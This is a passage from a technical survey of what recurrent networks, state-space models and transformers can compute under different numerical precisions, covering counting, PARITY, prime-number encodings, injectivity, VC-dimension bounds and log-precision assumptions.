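| aⁿbⁿ, n up to 100 | works up to n = 256, then rejects aⁿbⁿ and accepts aⁿbⁿ⁺¹ | accepts aⁿbⁿ⁺¹ for n > 38, rejects aⁿbⁿ for n > 198 |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿ, n up to 50 | works up to n = 100, rejects aⁿbⁿcⁿ for n > 120 | accepts a⁹b¹⁰c¹², rejects aⁿbⁿcⁿ for n > 63 |

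The GRU made mistakes even at lengths it had seen in training. On 1,000 random strings from and near each language, the LSTM was right in 100% and 98.6% of cases for the two languages respectively, and the GRU in 87.0% and 86.9%. Individual LSTM cells visibly counted up and down, while the GRU's activations showed no such pattern.

The LSTM eventually failed because its gates were not quite at their extreme values. A cell might add 0.99 for each a and subtract 0.98 for each b. After 100 of each, it holds 1 instead of 0, as if there had been an extra a. This error appears long before the count reaches the limit of the number format. A 32-bit float can count in steps of 1 up to 16,777,216, where adding 1 no longer changes it.

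Because of that last limit, an LSTM with a constant number of bits is still a finite automaton, so the "finite precision" of Weiss and colleagues must allow the counter to grow with the input. In *An Algebraic View of the Expressivity of Recurrent Language Models*, Nowak, Cotterell and Boumasmoud (2026) list the Weiss paper among several that assume finite precision without fully specifying the arithmetic.

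### Memory measured in bits

A network that reads strings from left to right and recognizes aⁿbⁿ needs a different state for each number of a's it must count. Suppose it were in the same state after i a's as after j a's, with i ≠ j. If i b's followed, it would give the same answer in both cases, but only the first string is in the language. Counting from 0 to n therefore takes n + 1 states, or log₂(n + 1) bits, which is about 10 bits for n = 1,000 and 20 bits for a million.

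*Sequential Neural Networks as Automata* (Merrill, 2019) uses this kind of counting to compare architectures. It allows one update per symbol and O(log n) bits per number, and it replaces each network with its saturated version, the limit reached by multiplying all parameters by a number N and letting N grow without bound. Every sigmoid then returns 0 or 1 and every tanh returns −1 or 1, which excludes encodings that depend on a number's low-order digits, such as the stack encoding.

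A saturated simple recurrent network with k neurons has at most 2ᵏ states, since each neuron is −1 or 1. A saturated GRU has at most 3ᵏ, because a neuron can also keep its initial value of 0. In a saturated LSTM, each step can extend a cell's range of possible values by one at each end. After n steps, a cell has at most 2n + 1 possible values, so k cells need at most k log₂(2n + 1) bits. Ten cells need at most about 110 bits after 1,000 steps.

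This is too little for a language such as the palindromes with a marked centre, which consist of a string, a marker and the same string reversed. Recognizing them requires remembering the first string, which takes n bits of state for a string of n bits. A counter machine with two counters and ten control states, for example, has at most 10 · 27² = 7,290 configurations after 13 symbols, but there are 8,192 binary strings of that length. Two of them must therefore lead to the same configuration, and the machine cannot distinguish which one's reversal should follow the marker.

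Trained networks are never fully saturated. A forget gate whose sigmoid receives the input 5 has the value 0.9933, so over 100 steps it reduces a stored count to about half. Doubling all the weights raises the input to 10 and reduces the loss over those 100 steps to less than half a per cent. Merrill proves that for every maximum length, large enough weights make the network agree with its saturated version on all strings up to that length. Rounding helps here because in 32-bit floats the sigmoid is exactly 1 for inputs above about 17.4.

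Merrill's experiments only partly confirmed the classification. Networks with two hidden units learned to predict the next symbol in strings of the form aⁿbⁿc, with n between 5 and 1,000, and Merrill tested them on n between 2,000 and 2,200. The classification implied that simple recurrent networks and GRUs could not count that far, but both reached an accuracy of at least 99.9%, as did the LSTM. When Merrill added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to their states, the accuracy of the simple network fell to 49.9% and that of the GRU to 53.9%, while the LSTM stayed at 99.9%. Training can evidently find encodings that use fine digits, at least for one counter, but noise prevents it. This weakens the expectation that gradient descent will miss such solutions, although a single count requires storing far less information in a number than a stack does.

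Merrill, Weiss and colleagues (2020), in *A Formal Hierarchy of RNN Architectures*, arranged saturated architectures by the bits of state they can use on inputs of length n:

| Bits of state | Architectures |
|---|---|
| constant | convolutional networks, simple recurrent networks, GRUs |
| proportional to log n | LSTMs, QRNNs, one layer of self-attention without position vectors |
| proportional to n | recurrent networks with a separate stack |

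Two architectures with the same amount of memory can still differ. The QRNN (quasi-recurrent neural network) updates its cells like an LSTM, but its gates depend only on the last few input symbols. It can count, but it cannot react to the count while reading. The language of all strings that begin with aⁿbⁿ, for some n of at least 1, and continue in any way shows the difference. An LSTM can note that the count has returned to zero and keep that information. For a QRNN, let j be larger than the number of symbols its gates can see, and compare

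aʲ bʲ aʲ bʲ aʲ bʲ and aʲ bʲ⁻¹ aʲ bʲ⁺¹ aʲ bʲ.

Only the string on the left is in the language. Both strings contain the same short substrings in a different order, so cells that only add and subtract end with the same values. Cells that reset do so again in the ending that both strings share, which makes their values equal too. No classifier that uses only the QRNN's final state can distinguish the two strings.

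In experiments with training strings of 64 symbols, a one-layer QRNN did worse on this language than an LSTM or a two-layer QRNN, as the theory predicts. The published figures come from a rerun, because the original experiments mistakenly used a weaker kind of QRNN.

### Linear recurrent networks at constant precision

Many newer recurrent language models have a linear update,

hₜ = Aₜhₜ₋₁ + bₜ

in which the matrix Aₜ and the vector bₜ depend on the layer's current input but not on its state. Two such steps combine into one step of the same form, with the matrix A₂A₁ and the vector A₂b₁ + b₂. A computer can therefore combine neighbouring steps in pairs, then pairs of pairs, and process a million symbols in 20 rounds. In the state-space model Mamba, Aₜ is diagonal and its entries are never negative, so each entry of the state has its own update h → ah + b with a ≥ 0.

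At constant precision, a network with a ≥ 0 cannot recognise PARITY. When a ≥ 0, a larger h never produces a smaller next value, and rounding to the nearest value preserves this order. As the network reads a run of 1s, h can therefore move in only one direction, and because it has finitely many possible values, it eventually stops changing. The layer above then receives a constant input, so it settles too. The network's answer therefore stops changing, but recognising PARITY requires it to change with every 1.

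Sarrof and co-authors described this limit exactly in 2024. As *Yggdrasil* (2026) reports, state-space models with non-negative gates and finite precision recognise exactly the star-free languages. These are the regular languages that one can build from finite sets with unions, concatenations and complements, without a repetition operator. They include the set of strings that begin with 0, but no language that requires counting modulo some number.

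A multiplier of −1 would be enough for PARITY, because it flips the sign of h at each 1. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) recounts proofs by Grazzi and co-authors that finite-precision linear networks whose matrices have only positive eigenvalues cannot solve PARITY, and that counting modulo 3 requires matrices that are not triangular. The linear network DeltaNet uses the matrix I − βkkᵀ, which multiplies the part of the state along the vector k by 1 − β if k has length 1. That factor is never negative when β lies between 0 and 1, but it can reach −1 if β can go up to 2, which lets the network recognise PARITY.

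For β = 2 the matrix is a reflection, and a reflection can swap two entries of the state. With k = (1, −1)/√2, it is

( 0 1 )
( 1 0 )

so a state of 0s and 1s remains exact. Any rearrangement of five objects takes at most four swaps, so a network that applies four such matrices per symbol can keep track of it. Products of enough matrices of this general form can handle every regular language. The architecture DeltaProduct applies several per symbol, while *Yggdrasil* selects one matrix per layer from a stored collection and uses the layer below to choose it.

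Even at constant precision, what a network can compute depends on the number format. Nowak and colleagues prove that diagonal state-space models with non-negative multipliers cannot count modulo an even number in floating-point arithmetic, but can for every even number with unsigned integers. Unsigned integers usually wrap around when they overflow, which breaks the order that the argument above relies on. An 8-bit unsigned integer that starts at 0 and gains 128 for every 1 in the input alternates between 0 and 128, which is enough to compute PARITY.

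### What growing precision adds

With logarithmic precision, a state-space model can count by adding 1 to or subtracting 1 from an entry of its state, so it is no longer limited to regular languages. In *On the Expressiveness of State Space Models via Temporal Logics*, Alsmann, Noori and Lange (2026) likewise distinguish fixed-width arithmetic, which gives only regular languages, from unbounded precision, which allows counting.

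But more precision does not remove every weakness. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, assume logarithmic precision and prove that Mamba and S4, an earlier state-space model, stay within TC0. That class contains PARITY but, under a standard conjecture, not the task of tracking five objects through a sequence of rearrangements. A finite automaton can do this task because five objects have only 120 possible orders, and so can a simple recurrent network with one-bit activations. The task is nevertheless complete for NC1, the class of problems solved by circuits of logarithmic depth whose gates have at most two inputs, so no TC0 circuit family can solve it unless the two classes are equal. *M²RNN* (2026) points out that following chess moves or evaluating programs is at least as hard. In experiments, S4 and Mamba had difficulty with such tasks.

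In *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?*, Merrill, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compare linear and nonlinear networks as precision grows. At constant precision both are finite automata, which NC1 circuits can simulate, so either kind needs growing precision to go beyond NC1. A Turing machine can simulate a nonlinear network with logarithmic precision by storing only the network's current state and the position in the input. The languages such a network recognizes are therefore in L, the class of languages that a Turing machine can decide with O(log n) bits of working memory. Merrill and colleagues prove that these networks can also solve some of the hardest problems in L and, with polynomial precision, some of the hardest in P.

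Linear networks stay within a smaller class, PNC1, even with polynomial precision. PNC1 contains the languages decided by arithmetic circuits of logarithmic depth, which add and multiply numbers and accept if the result is positive. The known inclusions are TC0 ⊆ NC1 ⊆ PNC1 ⊆ L ⊆ P, and nobody has proved that any of them is strict.

| Network | Constant precision | Growing precision |
|---|---|---|
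| Nonlinear recurrent network | exactly the regular languages | logarithmic: within L; polynomial: within P |
| Mamba | star-free languages | logarithmic: within TC0 |
| DeltaNet | PARITY if β can reach 2; all regular languages with enough matrices per symbol | polynomial: within PNC1 |

The lower class, PNC1, has a practical advantage because its circuits are shallower. For inputs of 64,000 to a million symbols, a circuit of depth log n has 16 to 20 levels, and Merrill and colleagues estimate that PNC1 circuits need about three times as many. The best general method for L needs a depth of about (log n)², or 256 to 400 levels. In their experiments, only nonlinear networks did well on a graph connectivity task that is complete for L. Nonlinear networks and linear ones of the DeltaNet type learned to multiply long sequences of matrices, while transformers and Mamba did not.

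At logarithmic precision, the whole state of a fixed-size recurrent network has only O(log n) bits, so the network cannot repeat an arbitrary string of n symbols. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) gives this bounded state as the reason linear recurrent networks do poorly on tasks that require a lot of recall. In theory, polynomial precision removes the limit, since one number can then hold the whole input.

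## Packing a whole input into one number with attention

A recurrent network needs n updates to collect n symbols in one number. A transformer can do it in a single attention step because attention adds up vectors from all positions. In their paper on saturated transformers, Merrill and colleagues used this to prove that a transformer with one layer, one attention head and rational numbers can recognise every formal language over the symbols 0 and 1.

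### A prime number for each position

Let pᵢ be the i-th prime number, so p₁ = 2, p₂ = 3 and p₃ = 5. The embedding turns a 1 at position i into the number 1/pᵢ and a 0 into 0. All attention scores are equal, so saturated attention averages over the whole input. Leaving out the factor 1/n for the moment, the input 101 gives the sum

1/2 + 0 + 1/5 = 7/10.

The denominator is divisible by 2 and 5 but not by 3, so the string has 1s at positions 1 and 3 and a 0 at position 2. This works for every string because the fraction is always in lowest terms. Its denominator is the product of the primes for the 1s, and its numerator is a sum with one term for each 1. Each of these primes divides every term except its own, so it does not divide the numerator.

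The published proof omits the factor 1/n, but averaging gives 7/30 for 101 instead of 7/10. Because 30 is also divisible by 3, the network would decode the input as 111. A second entry in each vector, equal to 1 at the first position and 0 everywhere else, easily fixes this. Its average is 1/n, and dividing 7/30 by ⅓ gives 7/10 again. The second entry also lets the network recover the input's length, which it can't get from the sum alone because 101 and 1010 have the same sum.

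The sum takes far more bits to write than any single contribution. The 100th prime, 541, has 10 bits, while the product of the first 100 primes has 730. For n ones, the denominator of the sum has about n log n bits.

Merrill and colleagues require the embedding, the scoring function and the feedforward step to be size-preserving, meaning that each one's output has at most a constant factor more bits than its input. The packing still works under this rule because the long number arises in the attention sum. The rule would exclude a simpler encoding that uses 1/2ⁱ in place of 1/pᵢ, since 1/2ⁱ takes about i bits to write and the position number i takes only about log i. With floats, whose denominators are all powers of two, a sum of n short numbers stays short, and saturated transformers stay within TC0.

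### Packing is useless without a decoder

After the attention step, the feedforward step turns the packed number into an answer. In the proof, it recovers the string from the denominator and then applies a function that returns 1 if the string is in the language and 0 otherwise. A function that returns a single bit is always size-preserving, even if no algorithm can compute it. To recognise the halting problem, the transformer therefore needs a feedforward step that already solves it. The proof assumes the computing power it attributes to the network, as does the proof that uses a real weight to list answers.

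Merrill and colleagues also prove a theorem that shows how little the attention step contributes. If the embedding may take time linear in n, the transformer can decide whatever its inner functions can decide within their time limit. For example, transformers with polynomial-time inner functions recognise exactly the languages in P.

In practice, the feedforward step is a ReLU network. Kozachinskiy (2024), in *Lower bounds on transformers with infinite precision*, points out that softmax attention at infinite precision can also pack the input into a number, and that a large enough ReLU network can then compute any function of the input, though the network may have to grow with the input. Dooley, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *VC Dimension and Expressivity of Real-Valued Transformers*, prove that a softmax transformer of fixed size has a VC dimension of at most order n⁴ on inputs of length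 n, even if its weights are real numbers. The class of all functions of n bits has VC dimension 2ⁿ, so for large n the transformer cannot compute some functions with any choice of weights. This holds even if the weights and position vectors change with n in any way, computable or not.

Dooley and colleagues present this as an answer to the prime encoding theorem. The theorem still holds because it allows any size-preserving function as the feedforward step, but it does not apply to transformers with ordinary feedforward layers.

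Merrill and colleagues do not offer the result as evidence that practical transformers can compute everything. They call the construction unrealistic because it uses prime numbers in the embedding and treats the feedforward step as a black box, whereas a real feedforward network with fixed weights cannot implement every computable function. They took the theorem as a reason to change the model, so they replaced rationals with floats.

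### Attention to a single position

Rational numbers do not help transformers with hard attention, which picks one position and ignores the rest. Yiding Hao, Dana Angluin and Robert Frank proved in 2022 that these transformers recognise only languages in AC0.

The reason is that their vectors can take only a limited number of different values. Before the first layer, a vector depends only on the symbol and its position, so binary inputs of length n produce at most 2n different vectors. If each layer has one attention head, each new vector depends on two old ones, the position's own and the one it attends to. There are therefore at most (2n)² different vectors after one layer and (2n)⁴ after two. For n = 100, these bounds are 200 vectors at the start, 40,000 after one layer, and 1.6 billion after two. The number of layers and heads is fixed, so the count is polynomial in n, and O(log n) bits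 are enough to label each vector, no matter how many digits its entries have.

A circuit can work with these labels instead of the vectors. It finds the highest score by comparing all pairs of positions in parallel. Every other step is a function of O(log n) bits, so its lookup table has polynomially many rows. AND gates can check the rows in parallel, and an OR gate can combine the results. The tables may contain anything, so the result is for non-uniform AC0. PARITY is not in AC0, so no transformer with hard attention recognises it.

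Michael Hahn had already proved this for PARITY in 2020 without using circuits. Hahn showed that fixing the symbols at a small share of the positions, say a tenth, can make the transformer's answer depend on at most c of the remaining symbols, where c is the same for every input length. A long enough input has more than c remaining symbols, so at least one of them does not affect the answer. Flipping that symbol changes the parity but not the answer. The argument needs no assumption about precision.

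Averaging removes this limit. A head that averages over all positions can produce a different number for each of the 2ⁿ inputs, as in the prime encoding.

### Contextual mappings

In 2020, Chulhee Yun and co-authors proved that transformers can approximate any continuous function from sequences to sequences of the same fixed length, on a bounded set of inputs. The central step in their proof is a contextual mapping, which assigns a different number to every position in every sequence. For example, the final 1 in 01 must get a different number from the final 1 in 11. Each number then identifies both the whole sequence and a position in it, so a feedforward step can look up the right output. Merrill and colleagues compare their construction to this one.

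Yun and co-authors built their decoder from ordinary feedforward layers, so it cannot do anything uncomputable, but this makes the transformer large. The first layers round the input to a grid, and the number of further layers depends on the number of possible grid sequences, which grows exponentially with the input length. Their theorem therefore gives a different transformer for each length, and these transformers get much larger as the length increases.

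### Are language models injective?

The constructions above use weights chosen by hand so that different inputs lead to different numbers. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) claim that, with probability 1, ordinary training also produces a decoder that maps any two different prompts to different vectors at the last token.

Their proof uses real-analytic functions, which are functions that a power series describes around every point. Polynomials and the exponential function are real-analytic, but ReLU is not, because of its kink. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of volume 0. The proof has four steps:

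1. For any two prompts, the squared distance between their last-token vectors is a real-analytic function of the weights, provided that the activation function is real-analytic too.
2. This distance is not zero everywhere. If the prompts first differ at some earlier token, for example, one can choose weights that make the last position attend almost entirely to that token. The weights for which the two prompts collide therefore have volume 0.
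3. The vocabulary and the maximum length are finite, so there are finitely many pairs of prompts, and the weights that make any pair collide still have volume 0. Initial weights drawn from a continuous distribution avoid them with probability 1.
4. A step of gradient descent cannot squeeze a region of positive volume into a set of volume 0, so the weights still avoid collisions after any fixed number of steps.

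Suppose a toy model encodes a string of two bits as ax₁ + bx₂, with random real weights a and b. The strings 10 and 01 collide only if a = b, and 00 and 11 only if a = −b. Each condition describes a line in the plane of possible weights, so random real weights almost surely avoid both. But if a and b are drawn independently and uniformly from the same 16 values, 10 and 01 collide with probability 1/16.

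At finite precision, a set of volume 0 can therefore have positive probability. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) extends the theorem to every layer and notes that the theorem does not cover training that uses low-precision updates or clips weights or gradients.

Counting also shows that real language models cannot be injective on all the prompts they accept. The last-token vector of Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 entries, or 65,536 bits at 16 bits per entry. Specifying one token from its vocabulary of about 128,000 takes about 17 bits. There are therefore more prompts of 3,900 tokens than possible vectors, so some of these prompts must produce the same vector. The model accepts prompts more than thirty times as long.

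Nikolaou and colleagues searched for collisions in six language models. They took 100,000 prompts from web text, Wikipedia and code, and compared the vectors for every pair of prompts, about 5 billion pairs per model. No two vectors were closer than 10⁻⁶, their threshold for a collision, and in the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B the closest pair was 0.62 apart. They then took the ten prompts with the closest vectors and appended every token in the vocabulary to each. For Gemma3-1B this gave more than 343 billion pairs and no collisions. Collisions are evidently rare among the kinds of prompts they tested, but these are a tiny fraction of all possible prompts, and the search did not target the prompt lengths at which counting guarantees collisions.

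Rounding the weights to 8 or 4 bits also produced no collisions in these tests. Von Strauss rounded the activations in Llama 3 and Qwen models and found no collisions at 8 bits but a modest number at 4 bits, mostly in the deeper layers. One would expect rounding the activations to cause more collisions than rounding the weights, because the weights are the same for all prompts and only the activations differ between them.

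Nikolaou and colleagues also recovered prompts from a model's vectors. Their algorithm works from left to right, trying tokens at each position until one reproduces the vector there. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens, it recovered every token from the vectors of GPT-2 Small. It tolerates errors in the vectors of up to half the distance between those of the closest candidate tokens, and it still worked on two models with 4-bit weights. But it uses the vectors at all positions, so each vector only has to distinguish the possible next tokens after a known beginning. Nobody has yet found an efficient way to recover the prompt from the last vector alone.

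### Where more digits do not help

Even if a vector identifies the whole prompt, a small network may be unable to use the information in it. In function composition, for example, the input lists the values of two functions g and h on the numbers 1 to n, followed by a number x, and the transformer has to output h(g(x)).

Earlier proofs that one layer is not enough for this task used communication complexity. Two people each hold part of the input and compute the attention output together. For H heads, vectors of length d and p bits of precision, they need to exchange about dHp bits. If the task requires about n bits, dHp must be at least about n. A small transformer might still meet this condition with n bits of precision.

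Kozachinskiy, Urrutia and colleagues (2025), in *Strassen Attention, Split VC Dimension and Compositionality in Transformers*, prove that this does not help. To define the split VC dimension of a function, they divide the input positions into two groups and treat the symbols in one group as parameters. The function then becomes a family of classifiers for the symbols in the other group. The split VC dimension is the largest VC dimension this family can have under any division.

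Their example is the function that returns 1 if exactly one of "x₁ and x₂" and "x₃ and x₄" is true. With x₂ and x₄ as parameters, the function returns x₂ when (x₁, x₃) = (1, 0) and x₄ when (x₁, x₃) = (0, 1), so the parameters can label these two points in all four ways. No other division of the variables gives more than two points, so the split VC dimension is 2.

For function composition it is at least n. Fix x = 1, let g(1) be the point to classify, and let the values of h be the parameters. Since h can be any function, any pattern of answers to whether h(g(1)) = 1 is possible across the n possible values of g(1).

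In a one-layer transformer, each head computes a weighted average at the output position. The numerator and denominator of this average are both sums of one part from each group of positions and a fixed part from the output position. The group that serves as parameters therefore affects the answer only through d + 1 real numbers per head. A result by Paul Goldberg and Mark Jerrum limits the VC dimension of any family with few real parameters and few arithmetic operations, however many digits the parameters have. So for a transformer to compute a function with a large split VC dimension, its vector length, its number of heads or its feedforward network must grow at least as fast as some fixed power of that dimension.

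Kozachinskiy and colleagues apply this to two more tasks. The first is finding three numbers in a list whose sum is divisible by a given number. The second is composing two relations, such as using a list of co-authors to determine which researchers share a co-author. Two layers are enough to compose functions, but Kozachinskiy and colleagues know of no way to compose relations with a fixed number of layers.

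For some tasks, extra digits do help. Kozachinskiy gives a one-layer transformer of constant size that recognises palindromes. Let a₁, a₂, … be the first half of the string and b₁, b₂, … the second half read backwards. The attention step computes a number proportional to

(a₁ − b₁) + (a₂ − b₂)/10 + (a₃ − b₃)/100 + …

which is 0 only for a palindrome. This takes O(n) bits. With much lower precision, the length of the vectors would have to grow as a power of n. The VC argument does not rule out the construction, because each second half matches only one first half. No two points can both get the label 1, so with this division the VC dimension is only 1.

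Chakrabarti, Pitassi and Alman (2026), in *Every Bit Counts*, found an even sharper dependence on precision for comparing two strings. For every p, they describe a comparison task and an input format for which a one-layer softmax transformer can solve the task with p bits of fixed-point precision, but none can with p − 1 bits.

A lower bound that holds at infinite precision is therefore stronger than one that assumes a certain number of bits, because it shows that the architecture itself has to grow. Under the weaker bound, longer numbers might still solve the problem, as they do for palindromes. Constructions, however, are stronger when they need fewer bits.

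Kozachinskiy and colleagues say that their limits obviously also apply to real transformers, which have finitely many bits. This is true if rounding does not change any answers, because then an exact transformer with the same weights solves the same task. But a network could depend on the rounding itself. Dooley and colleagues acknowledge this gap in their own bounds, but they reply that developers routinely round trained models to fewer bits without a catastrophic loss of accuracy, which suggests that real models do not depend on rounding.

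### Bounds for several layers

In July 2026, *Indexing* (Kozachinskiy, Opazo and Urrutia, 2026) proved the first infinite-precision bounds for more than one layer, though not for softmax transformers. In the paper's task, the input is n bits followed by a number i, and the output is the i-th bit. Recurrent networks, state-space models and masked linear-attention transformers cannot solve it with any fixed number of small layers. A recurrent network can store all n bits in one activation, but it has only one update left when i arrives, and a small network cannot extract an arbitrary digit in one update. A softmax transformer can still access all the positions, so it needs only one layer. In experiments with 64 bits, the other three kinds of network failed to learn the task with up to four layers.

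Dooley and colleagues' bound, from September 2026, covers softmax transformers with any fixed number of layers. Its exponent is 4 because softmax attention computes about n² exponentials, one for each pair of positions, and the theorem behind the bound contains the square of that number.

They also show a limit on how many digits of an input number such a transformer can use. As with ReLU networks, the limit comes from how often the output can switch. Reading the b-th binary digit takes about 2ᵇ switches, but the transformer's output can switch at most 2^O(n⁴) times, so it cannot read that digit if b grows faster than n⁴.

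A real-valued weight can still make a transformer recognise an undecidable language. Dooley and colleagues use Chaitin's Ω, the uncomputable probability that a randomly chosen program halts. One attention head computes the share of 1s in the input, and the feedforward step computes max(0, Ω − share), which is positive exactly when the share is below Ω. No algorithm can decide for every string whether its share of 1s is below Ω.

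Their bound is also less specific than the one-layer results. It implies that no transformer of a given size can compute certain functions that depend only on how often each of six symbols occurs, but it does not identify any of these functions, and they may be uncomputable. Proving a sufficiently strong limit for a particular task over a fixed alphabet would be a breakthrough in circuit complexity, because transformers can simulate a class of constant-depth circuits for which nobody has proved such a limit.

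### The effect of one changed token

Hahn's 2020 paper also gives an argument about softmax attention. If the attention scores stay within fixed limits, no position can receive more than a constant multiple of an equal share of the attention. Changing one symbol in an input of length n then changes the output at the last position by at most a constant times 1/n. Changing any one symbol also flips the answer to PARITY, so the gap between the outputs for "yes" and "no" must shrink to zero as the input grows.

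In Hahn's setting every position attends to the whole input. In a decoder, position j attends only to the first j positions, so a changed token can have a larger effect on early positions. Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, prove that for a decoder with L layers, changing one token other than the last moves the output by at most

C · (ln n)^(L−1) / n,

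where C depends only on the transformer. In the first layer, the changed token gets at most about 1/j of the attention at position j, so the vector there changes by about 1/j. In the second layer, the last position averages these changes. They add up to 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … + 1/n, which is about ln n, and the average is about (ln n)/n. Every further layer contributes another factor of ln n. The bound is tight up to the constant, because a transformer that attends equally to all earlier positions in every layer reaches it.

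With three layers, the factor after C is about 0.05 for 1,000 tokens and 0.0002 for a million, but C can be enormous. If the attention scores lie between −10 and 10, one position can have e²⁰, or about 485 million, times as much weight as another. The upper limit on its share of the attention, e²⁰/n, is below 1 only when the input has more than about 485 million tokens, so it gives no information about shorter inputs.

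The bound limits transformers that must answer with a fixed margin, meaning that the score of the chosen token always exceeds every other score by at least some ε > 0. Suppose two long inputs differ in one token but require different answers. The transformer's scores on the two inputs differ by too little to change the first token it writes. It then reads that token back, and the same reasoning applies to the next one, so it produces the same chain of thought and the same answer for both inputs. That answer must be wrong for one of them, even if the transformer has infinite precision. Qiao and colleagues extend this to pairs of inputs that differ in up to about n^α tokens, for any fixed α below 1, and point out that ordinary arithmetic contains such pairs at every length.

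A transformer can avoid the bound if its attention scores grow with the input's length. Dooley and colleagues do this in a one-layer transformer that looks up the bit at a given position. Their vector for position i contains i and i², so one position can get more than three quarters of the attention at any input length. Qiao and colleagues use rotary position embeddings, which only rotate vectors, so the scores stay bounded.

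Without a fixed margin, the transformer can choose the token with the highest score even if its lead is tiny. For this case, Qiao and colleagues prove that a trained transformer has probability 0 of being right on all inputs if three conditions hold: the trained weights follow a continuous distribution, changing one token can change the answer at infinitely many input lengths n, and the number of permitted chains of thought for each input grows more slowly than √n by more than a logarithmic factor. This is because two almost identical inputs can lead to different tokens only if the difference between two of the output biases lies in a narrow interval, and these intervals shrink towards zero width as n grows.

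This proof relies on the same idealisation as the injectivity theorem, and finite precision affects both in the same way. A value that has probability 0 when the biases range over the real numbers can have positive probability when they can take only finitely many values. Qiao and colleagues leave open whether an infinite-precision transformer of their kind can be Turing-complete if it needs no margin and may use any chain of thought. Jorge Pérez and co-authors had already proved Turing completeness for a model with hard attention and different position vectors.

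## Why proofs assume precision logarithmic in the input length

Most current proofs about transformers assume that every number has at most c log n bits on inputs of length n, for some constant c. With c = 2, this allows 20 bits for an input of 1,024 symbols and about 40 bits for a million. Kolaitis and Sengupta say this choice is common because theorists widely regard arbitrary real numbers as unrealistic, and because a fixed number of bits prevents attention from spreading evenly over long inputs.

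### What log n bits can hold

Giving each of n positions a distinct label takes at least log n bits. About the same number is enough to count to n, and a few times that is enough for one position to store a pointer to another. In their paper on saturated transformers, Merrill and colleagues use such pointers to store a tree. Each position stores its symbol, its own number and its parent's number, so each vector has O(log n) bits and the n vectors together hold the whole tree.

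No vector of fixed length can hold the tree, or even the input, once n is large. The 20 bits in the example are enough to identify two positions but not to store 1,024 arbitrary symbols. This rules out constructions that collect the whole input in one number and pass it to a powerful function. The transformer has to leave the information spread over the positions and process it in parallel.

### The word size of random-access machines

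Theorists who study ordinary algorithms faced a similar choice in the 1970s. They often use a random-access machine, an idealised computer whose numbered memory cells each hold an integer. If every operation counts as one step, however long the integers are, this machine is implausibly powerful. Hartmanis and Simon (1974), in *On the Power of Multiplication in Random Access Machines*, showed that with multiplication and bitwise logic it can solve, in polynomially many steps, every problem that a Turing machine can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. These include all NP-complete problems, for which nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm on a Turing machine. Schönhage (1979), in *On the Power of Random Access Machines*, showed that the machine can also solve NP-complete problems in polynomially many steps if it has integer division instead of bitwise logic.

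The machine gets its power from repeated squaring. Starting from 2 and squaring m times gives a number with 2ᵐ + 1 bits, so 30 steps produce more than a billion bits. The machine can use such numbers to test whether any assignment of true and false satisfies a logical formula. With two variables, x and y, there are four assignments. The number 0101 lists the value of x in each of them, and 0011 lists the value of y. For the formula "x and not y", the machine flips the bits of 0011 to get 1100, then computes 0101 AND 1100 = 0100. The result is not zero, so some assignment satisfies the formula. With 30 variables, each list has about a billion bits, but the machine can produce it with a few dozen multiplications, and each "and", "or" or "not" in the formula still counts as one step.

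A large number can help even a machine that didn't compute it. Brand (2013), in *Computing with and without arbitrary large numbers*, studies machines that receive one extra integer whose only special property is that it is large enough. Earlier work had shown that such an integer alone makes some problems easier, and Brand characterises its effect in general.

One remedy is to count operations on longer numbers as more steps, and the other is to limit the length of the numbers. In the word RAM, which Michael Fredman and Dan Willard introduced in 1990, each cell holds a word of at least log n bits, so one word can hold the address of any input item. Analyses of algorithms usually assume that the word length is also at most proportional to log n. Log precision applies the same convention to transformers, so a number is long enough to address the input, but one operation cannot do an exponential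 amount of work.

### Sums of short floats stay short

An attention head adds up n vectors, so the argument requires both the vectors and their sum to be representable in few bits. Merrill and colleagues prove that the sum is for floats, which they define as fractions whose denominators are powers of two.

Suppose the numerators have at most a bits and no denominator exceeds 2ᵇ. Writing all the fractions with the denominator 2ᵇ lengthens each numerator by at most b bits. Summing n of these numerators adds at most another log n bits, so the sum's numerator has at most a + b + log n bits. For 1,024 floats with a = b = 10, this bound is 30 bits. If a and b are O(log n), the length of the sum is also O(log n).

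Rationals have no such common denominator. In the prime encoding, the fractions for a string of 1,024 ones have denominators of at most 13 bits, but their sum has a denominator of about 11,600 bits.

Saturated attention also divides the sum by the number m of tied positions. Since 1/m is usually not a float, the model has to round it. Taken literally, the rule in the paper's appendix rounds ⅓ to ¼ and ⅕ to ⅛. Keeping 2 log n bits instead would make the averages much more accurate without affecting the bound.

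The position vectors start with O(log n) bits, and each internal function lengthens its input by at most a constant factor. These two facts and the lemma on sums imply that every value in every layer has O(log n) bits. Merrill and colleagues conclude that saturated transformers with floats recognise only languages in non-uniform TC0. Their circuits look up the attention scores in tables, compare all pairs of scores to find the highest, set the values at other positions to 0, and add the remaining values with threshold gates.

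These transformers can still recognise the strings with more 1s than 0s, which no AC0 circuit family can do, because one head that attends equally to all positions can compare the share of 1s with the share of 0s. The researchers also trained one-layer transformers on this task with strings averaging about 50 symbols and tested them on strings averaging up to about 250. The model without position vectors generalised best.

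The theorem does not cover softmax attention because softmax uses the exponential function, whose output can take many more bits to write than its input. The number 1,000 takes 10 bits, while the integer part of e¹⁰⁰⁰ takes 1,443.

### Transformers that round every result

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, extended the result to softmax by rounding every intermediate value to p bits. They call a function p-precision if it meets two conditions:

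- Its inputs and its output have at most p bits each.
- A Turing machine can compute it with p bits of working memory.

In a log-precision transformer, a whole vector has p = c log n bits, where n is the input length and c is a constant, so a longer vector means a larger c. The conditions apply to the function that scores a pair of positions, the function that combines the heads' outputs into a new vector, and the arithmetic in between.

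The second condition prevents a function from turning its 20-bit input into a number with a billion bits, computing with that number and returning a short answer. It also excludes a function that takes the number i and returns 1 exactly if the i-th Turing machine halts. A Turing machine with O(log n) bits of memory has only polynomially many configurations, so any such machine that halts does so in polynomial time.

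To simulate the transformer, Merrill and Sabharwal use lookup tables for the functions of a few vectors and threshold gates for the sums.

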